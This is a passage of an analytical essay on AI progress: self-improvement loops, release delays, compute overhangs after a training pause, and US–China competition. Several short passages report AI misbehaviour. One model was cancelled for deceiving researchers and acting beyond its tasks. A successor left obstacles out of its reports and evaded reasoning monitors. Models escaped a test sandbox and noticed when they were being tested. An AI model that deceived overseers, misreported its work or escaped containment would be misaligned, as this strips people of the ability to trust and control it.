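Fixed hardware may also limit how useful the copies' new methods are. Some of the largest gains appear only in very large training runs, as the previous section described. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which further improvements have no effect until the developer gets more compute. If real progress is anything like this, estimates of r from decades of growing compute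 are too high for a period when compute is fixed.

### Every new model takes time to train

A main training run can last three months or more. If each generation of copies has to wait that long for the next, quick discoveries won't speed up progress much. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still give the new model 10 times as much effective compute. The copies could also keep improving an existing model through post-training and better tools.

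*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can grow much more slowly when improvements have to wait for a new model. Most mathematical models treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made all the copies better. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 1 and improves at a rate of A² every three months, where A is its current capability. If improvement is continuous, capability reaches infinity after three months. If the gains arrive only with a new model every three months, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 at the end of the year. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but capability never reaches infinity.

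Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time* and proves that growth in steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Halving it every round would be enough, but shrinking it to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the first round's time, and so on, would not. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

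This rules out the infinities in the equations, which hardly anyone expected in reality, but it is less reassuring about what could happen in a year, as the figure of 1,806 suggests. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit with a different model, in which gains in AI capability speed up later research while further progress gets harder. If the first effect is twice as strong as the second, an extra improvement can at most double with each development cycle, however much research effort the developer adds. Training time therefore seems more likely to slow the loop than to stop it.

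In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and his colleague Thomas Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years. In the paper's forum version, they call their model "extremely basic" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They also quote the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says a millionfold improvement in software could take a developer from 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people to 30 million much more capable ones that think 120 times as fast.

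### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's help with research was already strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more staff or more compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × 6.5 > 1

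A model gains 6.5 index points when training becomes about 2.7 times more efficient. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. With that return, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra index point made research at least 15% more productive.

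Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when AI help had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would require roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

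"Not yet" is a reasonable reading of the data, but it is not secure, because it depends on the assumed return to research. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimate of 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again.

Most of the other evidence comes from the developers themselves. Chan and colleagues report the first two figures in this table, and Cunningham and colleagues report the rest.

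| Measure | Change or result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than human researchers | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
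| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally | 100 times higher after six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times | Survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI |

Even the simplest of these figures varies. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher share than the table. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

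The table shows how much work AI does at these companies, but not how much faster their models improve. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through AI assistance would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. By this estimate, its staff could report a fourfold gain while progress was still well short of twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the estimate. Its author guesses that progress would be twice as fast if researchers worked about five times as fast, and that working 40 times as fast would speed it up much more. If that is right, either Anthropic's progress was already nearly twice as fast or the fourfold figure was too high.

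METR made a newer and more independent measurement by examining Anthropic's internal data and unreleased models and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

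This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's estimate, which covers overall progress. AI research tools should help most with well-specified tasks, because they can check their own results. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could accelerate on such tasks while less clearly defined work lags behind.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop has passed its threshold. In Burtsev's model, progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, and it can become self-sustaining before anyone notices it accelerating. METR found that most of the speed-up came from AI helping human researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This result doesn't directly test Eth and Davidson's r, which describes what happens after copies have replaced those researchers.

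## What builds up when a finished model is held back

A developer can use a new model internally on the day training ends, while the public may wait months for it. During that time the developer can train other models, buy chips and improve the model it already has. Delaying a release therefore mostly hides the developer's progress, whereas pausing training would slow it. AI Impacts points out that developers that learn mainly from training their models, rather than from selling them, can keep learning how to build stronger ones without releasing any.

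Successor models accumulate while a finished model is held back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and was testing GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of the month. A developer that waits six months to release a model will usually have a better one by then. It will also have improved the original through post-training, found cheaper ways to run it, and bought more chips to run it on.

The results of internal use also accumulate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during pre-release testing, the company's new model designed three working electronic devices, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, an Anthropic engineer had more than 1,000 agents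 write, test and review code for eight days, which produced a working prototype of an operating system. A developer keeps such results, including any that speed up its own research, even if it never releases the model.

Holding a model back also hurts its developer. AI Impacts notes that sales pay for further development, users generate useful data, and impressive products attract researchers. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, adds that rivals can use each week of delay to win over customers, investors and staff. A long delay would therefore slow internal progress somewhat, though a company with large revenue from its existing models can afford to wait for a while.

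### How large the gap becomes

Suppose a developer's internal capability rises by g points a year and it releases each model d years after finishing it. Then:

release gap = g × d

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used, the best models have gained about 14 to 16 points a year. A six-month delay therefore produces a gap of 7 to 8 points between the model the public uses and the one the developer's staff use, about the difference between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026).

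Once a developer is holding back every model for six months, the public sees the same rate of progress as before, but six months late. If the developer then ends the delay and releases its newest model immediately, the level of its public models jumps by 7 or 8 points in a day.

The time between releases matters as well, because the gap keeps growing until the next one. If p years pass between releases, the gap is g × d just after a release and g × (d + p) just before the next. At 15 points a year, three release plans compare as follows:

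| Release plan | Gap just after a release | Gap just before the next | Size of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two months, without delay | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Every two months, each model six months old | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Once a year, without delay | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The last two plans have similar average gaps, at 8.75 and 7.5 points, but the steps are six times bigger with one release a year. The delay therefore matters more to someone worried about how far a developer is ahead of everyone else, and the size of the steps matters more to someone worried about sudden change.

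The formula leaves out rival developers. If one company holds back a model while another releases one nearly as good, releasing the held-back model later adds little to what the public can already do. The full gap opens only if all the leading developers wait, which is unlikely without a rule. Such a rule is now plausible in the United States, where, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos led the White House to introduce what amounts to compulsory approval of frontier models before release.

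The value of g can also change during the delay. If AI assistance doubled the pace of internal progress, six months would add 14 to 16 points instead of 7 or 8. A gap of a given size can matter a lot or very little, depending on whether it includes an ability such as breaking into well-protected computers without human help.

### How many copies a delayed launch can serve

A model released late can reach more people at once, because the developer has had time to cut its running cost and add chips:

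copies at release = copies at completion × saving in running cost × growth in chips

Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model when training ends, then holds the model back for six months. If the cost of running each copy follows the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of fixed performance described earlier, it drops by a factor of 3.6 over that period. If the developer's stock of chips also doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1.4. The developer could then run about 510,000 copies.

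This estimate is probably too high. Prices fall partly because chips improve, which the growth in computing capacity may already include, and partly because companies accept lower profits. Developers also often lower the price of a given ability by training a smaller model that matches the old one, so many of the 510,000 copies would be of the newer model.

The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes, so the price per token and the price per task can move very differently. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Its tokens cost 20% less, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI also claims that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026,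 *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If the cost follows list prices, the model must have used less than half as many tokens per task.

The table shows how much the choice affects the estimate for a six-month delay, assuming 100,000 copies at the start and 1.4 times as many chips at the end.

| Assumption about running cost | Saving | Copies at release |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't change | None | 140,000 |
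| It falls 20% every 75 days, like Astra's token price | 1.7 times | 240,000 |
| It falls to a third once, like Astra's cost per task | 3 times | 420,000 |
| It falls 13-fold a year, like the price of fixed performance | 3.6 times | 510,000 |

Cost per task is a better measure than token price of how much work a launch makes available. Token prices overstate the savings when a new model writes longer chains of reasoning, and understate them when it is more concise, as Astra was. However, the Astra figure comes from one benchmark that OpenAI chose to publish, and prices are an imperfect guide to computation. On 9 November Anthropic cut the price of its best public model to $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Eight days later OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that competition influenced them as well as running cost.

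### Models that developers have held back

Developers rarely say when they finished training a model, so most of the delays below are minimums, counted from the date outsiders first knew the model existed.

| Model | Known to exist | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Similar abilities in Claude Fable, 9 June 2026 | At least 2 months |
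| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | No date given in October 2026 | Unknown |

The public may know little about the gap between a developer's released and unreleased models, as the GPT-4 case shows. In November 2022, three months after GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model. Millions of people formed their first impression of chatbots from it, though OpenAI already had a better model.

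Anthropic split its release by capability. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without offering it to the public, then launched Claude Fable in June. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* that Fable gave ordinary subscribers the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic released updated versions in September and November.

Fable and Mythos are now the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when a Fable user asks for help with a risky task, such as writing code to exploit a security flaw, a filter blocks the request and an older, weaker model answers instead. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions. For most work, then, the release gap has nearly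 closed, but it remains in hacking and much of biology for anyone without approval, a difference that a single index score can't show.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a short delay, despite serious doubts about its safety. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had warned the unreleased model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI confirmed this when it released Astra and said it had strengthened its protections. According to 80,000 Hours, the company had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more tests. Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test, and the testers told OpenAI before the release that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

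OpenAI instead cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so it didn't lose much of the work behind the cancelled product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed it, after cutting off their internet access. The next public release after GPT-6 Astra was GPT-6.2 Astra.

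The mathematics model is unusual because OpenAI published its output before releasing the model. In September 2026 the company said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that later that month OpenAI claimed the model had also solved more than 100 long-standing problems within its first month of training. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results.

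According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians had not yet checked many of the proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that some could contain errors. If most of them are correct, a few weeks of internal use will have produced results that would take mathematicians years to read. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI was working to release the model but had given no date.

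At today's pace of 15 points a year, the known delays would produce gaps of 1 to 9 index points. Outsiders can't check these estimates because developers don't regularly publish scores for their unreleased models. The cases do support the formula's implication that a release may close the gap only briefly. Within weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had both an improved version and a mathematics model that the public couldn't use.

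### Several small releases or one long wait

People who favour releasing models in steps think society adapts better to several small changes than to a large one. OpenAI has long used this argument to defend its own approach to releases, which it calls "iterative deployment". AI Impacts asks how much better it would be to spread two years of progress over two years than to have it all arrive at once at the end. It expects smoother progress to help governments, auditors and the bodies that write technical standards. It also argues that time is most valuable when AI is close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with.

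Some of these benefits don't require a public release. Safety researchers can study a held-back model if the developer gives them access. AI Impacts thinks preparing society mostly requires widespread use, although frightening demonstrations can achieve part of the effect. A delay therefore loses much less of the benefit if outside researchers can work with the model than if it is kept secret.

Releasing models in steps should also reveal faults while the models are still fairly weak. Anthropic's safety filters are a modest example. In early testing across its products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Seeing customers' requests probably helped the company identify harmless ones that the earlier filters had blocked.

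Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This improvement doesn't necessarily support gradual releases, because these were Anthropic's own tests and the company might have made the same progress without releasing the earlier versions. Customers would then never have used the model that escaped most often. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, so its behaviour in real use may be worse than the 3.1% figure suggests.

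Holding a model back for more testing helps only if the developer can fix what the tests reveal. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI took seven weeks to release a replacement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's safety report on the new model. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. The wait kept a worse model away from customers, but it didn't produce one that was clearly more trustworthy than the model they already had.

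Waiting has clearer benefits for people who repair software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find security flaws with successive Claude models. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. If Anthropic had given everyone unrestricted access at once, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before Mozilla repaired them. But Grinstead said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on measures of bug discovery. Each new generation can find flaws the last one missed, so defenders need early access to each one.

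80,000 Hours notes that a finished model can be stolen, or might try to escape, before its developer releases it. A model that customers use over the internet can also be stolen after release, because its parameters remain on the company's servers. But a thief who steals a held-back model gets abilities that hardly any defender has seen.

### What a six-month delay would do to Chinese competitors

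In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk examined the common objection that delays would let Chinese developers catch up, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. That comparison uses release dates, which understate the American lead because American companies often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analysis adds two months to correct for this.

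The think tank IFP calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months by training on American models' output (distillation). ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because followers can also buy training material cheaply once it is a few months old, copy methods that others have already tested, and steal secrets. It calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

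If drafting is worth about six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold back every model for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. Their releases slip by roughly as much as the American ones, so the gap between public models hardly changes. But American companies keep improving their internal models during the delay, so ChinaTalk expects it to preserve the true American lead, and possibly widen it.

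The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much lagging developers rely on released models to keep up. A delay would not stop spying or keep researchers from sharing ideas in conversation. American companies have also begun to block distillation in other ways, such as by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If these measures keep working that well, a delay would prevent much less additional copying.

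Access limits and hidden reasoning may not keep protecting models from being copied. ChinaTalk describes resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and research in which a model learned to reconstruct hidden reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming ability, since customers have to see the code and the actions a model takes. Chinese developers can test that code and train on whatever passes. In one campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax, about 13 million exchanges with Claude focused on programming by agents. Delaying a model's release would protect its programming ability better than hiding its reasoning does, and programming is the ability that matters most for automating AI research.

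Recent events are consistent with ChinaTalk's reasoning but don't prove it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. But the United States also restricted Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres that month, and the threat of longer delays comes mainly from that rule.

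Chinese developers could also respond by copying less. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he argued that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it difficult to overtake. If a long American delay persuaded more companies to develop their own methods, the delay would benefit the United States less over time.

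### What outsiders can see

It is hard to prepare for a gap that nobody outside the company can measure. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on the use of advanced AI inside the companies that build it. The report warned that a company could use such systems to speed up its own research, and gain a great deal of power, while governments and the public knew only its older products. Laws and safety tests that apply at public release would come too late to prevent this.

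Outsiders could try to infer what is happening inside AI companies from indirect signs, such as job advertisements or spending on chips. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider these signs far less reliable than measurements from inside the companies, at least for the automation of AI research. They add that companies may not volunteer such measurements, because a company that shares them alone may help its competitors or damage its reputation. They therefore suggest common standards or agreements arranged by governments.

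Companies have recently allowed more inspection. METR and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR's separate study of Anthropic's internal research, published a few days before the release, also covered unreleased models. These arrangements show that outsiders with access can measure a release gap, but Anthropic chose to grant that access. OpenAI disclosed much less about its mathematics model and did not name it.

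Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's safety report describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first *externally* released model to reach the "High" level of ability to improve AI. This wording leaves open whether an earlier internal model had already reached that level.

### How sudden a release is in practice

A large release gap does not necessarily produce an equally large shock, because developers often open access gradually. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 as a preview while it continued testing with partners. Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos and has relaxed Fable's filters over time. In both cases, different groups got different abilities months apart.

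A shortage of computing power to run a model can also slow its launch. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot AI admitted within days of launching Kimi K2 in 2025 that the service was extremely slow. DeepSeek reportedly postponed a model to avoid the same problem. Both companies publish their models' parameters, so customers can turn to other providers with more chips. A company that keeps its parameters secret can use a delay to add capacity, so its model may spread to users faster after a late release than after an early one.

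Businesses are slower still to adopt AI. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, cites a Stanford survey in which 88% of organisations used AI for at least one business function, but use of AI agents remained below 10% in almost every function. It also cites a study by the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, in which workers spent 5.7% of all working time using generative AI in August 2025. These figures describe 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, but companies still have to connect models to their data, reorganise work and train staff, which takes time after a release.

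Most business customers also don't use the best models they could buy, according to Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of Savvi AI, in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. OpenAI calls this unused ability of public models "capability overhang". Customers' own habits and organisation keep them from using it, so a new release adds to it rather than reducing it. Such customers would lose very little if a developer held back a model for six months.

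Some companies use AI far more than the average, however. PYMNTS cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI developers' revenue from companies. These customers already have the staff and software to switch quickly to a better model. A release may therefore change work at a few companies within days while most hardly notice it.

Controls on access to a model work only until somebody publishes the parameters of an equally capable one, which anyone with enough chips can then run without the original developer's filters. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that such open-weight models were three to six months behind the best models. It suggests that chip restrictions and barriers to distillation could increase the lag to nine months.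 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

These lags show roughly how long a staged release can protect defenders. If defenders get a model two months before the public, and an open-weight equivalent appears six to nine months after the public release, they have eight to eleven months to fix the flaws the model can find. Delaying the public release by another six months would add up to six months to this period if open-weight developers need to learn from the released model. If they can make the same progress without it, the delay won't postpone their model, which could appear before the original is public.

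Criminals can start using a new model without the reorganisation a large company needs. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told PYMNTS that new AI abilities turn up in attacks on bank call centres about three to six months after release. The attacks then spread within weeks, he said, while banks must go through their normal purchasing process to get better defences.

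## What builds up when training stops and chips keep coming

A pause in training, unlike a delayed release, stops developers from training their next model, but it doesn't stop factories from making chips. If the factories keep making more and better chips, the largest training run that developers could do keeps growing during the pause. When the pause ends, the first new model may be far more capable than the last one trained before it. Some people who worry about AI risk oppose a pause because they expect it to replace gradual progress with a jump.

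Zach Stein-Perlman examined the argument in a 2023 post for AI Impacts. A jump can happen only if the restriction ends suddenly or somebody gets around it, and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. Stein-Perlman compared two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the first, a curve of possible progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as they can train again. A two-year pause then has no lasting effect on capability, but two years of progress arrive almost at once. In the second, developers resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so there is no jump and everything comes two years later. Stein-Perlman expected the real outcome to fall between the two models, but did not know where.

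The answer also affects how much of its lead a developer loses if it pauses while its rivals continue. If it catches up fully after the pause, it soon recovers its lead, but if its progress merely resumes, the lead shrinks by the length of the pause.

To judge where reality falls between the two models, Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If methods improve 2.7 times a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, that compute was about a fiftieth as effective in 2018 as in 2022. The 2018 model would have been better than GPT-3 and much worse than GPT-4. So developers can't catch up fully if research on methods stops along with the big training runs.

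Developers get better at large training runs with practice. Stein-Perlman thought a 10²⁸ FLOP training run would go better if the developer had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, though it is unclear by how much. A pause would also interrupt the revenue, data and staff that each better model brings in, which makes full catch-up even less likely.

### How large the jump could be after two years

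Suppose the largest training runs were growing fivefold every year before a two-year pause. If developers fully catch up to that trend when the pause ends, their first run will be 25 times larger than the last one before the pause.

The growth has several sources, however. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, used an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of nearly four a year must come from spending more on chips and running them for longer. If developers spend the same amount after the pause as before it, the first new run is only 1.7 times larger. If chip production, investment and know-how also stall, the run is no larger than before.

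Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency gives a rough idea of how much these runs would raise capability. The table is based on the assumption that an increase in compute helps as much as an equal increase in efficiency.

| What accumulates in two years | First run afterwards | Gain in index points | Equivalent at 15 points a year |
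|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, money and know-how | 25 times larger | 21 | 17 months of progress |
| Only cheaper computing | 1.7 times larger | 3.6 | 3 months of progress |
| Nothing | Same size | 0 | None |

If researchers also keep improving their methods 2.7-fold each year, the first two rows each gain about 13 points. The total in the first row is then slightly more than the 30 points that two ordinary years would bring.

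Even the largest of these jumps would take time, because the developer has to free the chips from other work, connect them, and complete a training run that may last three months or more. When the run finishes, the developer will also have a larger hardware overhang. Under the Chinchilla rule, the cluster for a run 25 times larger can run about five times as many copies of the new model as the earlier cluster could of the earlier model.

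### Would anybody keep buying the chips?

The gap between 1.7 and 25 depends mostly on whether companies keep buying chips they are barred from using for large training runs. Belrose expected hardware to keep improving because most pause proposals would not restrict chip research. Graphics chips have so many other uses that stopping work on them would be politically hard for governments. At the rate of improvement she used, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If a government lifted the ban all at once, developers could immediately use these gains for training.

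Belrose considered this dangerous because she thought nearly all of the catastrophic risk from badly behaved AI came from fast takeoffs. When each system is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can study its faults and use older, well-tested systems to help correct it. They lose that chance if capability jumps suddenly. She also pointed out that existing models would improve during a pause, since cheaper computing lets them try more ideas before answering. A reader replied that this improvement doesn't build up an overhang, because people would be using the better chips to run existing models all along.

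Her figures don't imply a large jump after a short pause. Even if the pause lasted ten years, cheaper computing at constant spending would increase the size of the first new training run only as much as about 21 months of the usual fivefold yearly growth.

A post drafted in August 2023 and later published on LessWrong went further and questioned whether hardware would keep improving at the same rate. Chip companies plan their research and factories around expected demand, and a pause would cut demand from AI developers and discourage investors and people thinking of joining the field. If a pause held back only one input while the others continued, a sharp rise afterwards would be unsurprising. But if all the inputs slow down, developers who get past one bottleneck soon meet the next, and they have to do some of the work in sequence. The author took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence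 that hardware would not simply pile up.

The post also compares the overhang with the direct benefit of a pause. A three-year pause gives safety researchers more time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived within those three years. The overhang takes time away from them only if developers use it up much faster than AI would have advanced through the same stages without a pause. People who fear overhangs often expect those last stages to take only a couple of years, so developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, for researchers to lose much time.

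One commenter answered with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia might release three new generations of graphics cards in that time, each four times better than the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. Better methods could contribute another factor of 64. If developers' willingness to spend also doubled every year, adding a factor of eight, the first training run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

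The hardware part of this estimate seems much too high. The factor of four came from comparing how fast two graphics cards run models, and three generations in three years would be unusually quick. At Belrose's rate, a dollar would buy only 2.3 times as much compute after three years. If training runs would have grown fivefold each year and developers caught up completely after the pause, hardware and spending together would give a factor of 125, compared with the commenter's 512. The estimate for methods is more reasonable, since it amounts to a fourfold improvement each year.

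The commenter argued more convincingly that demand for chips would continue, because Nvidia also sells them for video games and people would keep using existing AI models during a pause. The post's author replied that a company cautious enough to cause a shortage during a boom might be even more cautious if its largest customers cut their orders. Another reader thought that a pause limited to the largest training runs, which seemed the only realistic kind, would leave about 90% of the overhang problem because nearly all other research would continue.

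Events since 2023 have strengthened the case that chips would keep coming during a pause in training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to serve customers in 2025, and demand from agents helped cause the shortage of spring 2026. If training stopped now, companies would still want more chips to run their existing models. But those chips would be in use when the pause ended, so a developer would have to stop serving some paying customers to use them for training.

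### Does building AGI sooner avoid the problem?

If waiting creates an overhang, building AGI sooner might seem to prevent one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in a 2023 essay, reproduced on LessWrong as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many of his colleagues thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, and that an early AGI seemed more likely to improve slowly "due to less of a compute overhang".

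It makes some sense to prefer that AGI arrive while chips are scarce, because its developer could then run fewer copies of it. But a late arrival doesn't always mean that unused training compute has built up. If AGI takes ten years because the problem is hard, and developers use each new chip for training as soon as they get it, no stock builds up. If developers stop training for ten years while chip production continues, a stock does build up, and they can use it when they start again. A late arrival is an argument against a pause only in the second case.

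Developing AI quickly can also increase the number of chips. ChatGPT's success led companies to invest heavily in AI hardware. A developer that built AGI in 2026 would have had far more chips available than one that built it in 2022, partly because OpenAI had moved quickly.

The same essay also contains a proposal that could create the overhang it warns about. In the version on OpenAI's site, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. If chip production grew faster than this limit, the available chips would eventually support a larger training run than the agreement permitted.

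### How the restriction ends

Stein-Perlman listed several ways a limit on training could end suddenly. It might expire on a fixed date, a court might find it illegal, or a government might repeal it after seeing a rival country pull ahead. Developers could evade a national limit by moving abroad or hiding their training runs. If the limit holds and nobody evades it, the unused capacity never causes a jump in capability.

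Another essay in the 2023 debate argued that the overhang could prolong a pause. Governments might keep extending the pause for fear that capability would jump as soon as they lifted it, a danger that would grow with every year they waited. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. The essay estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

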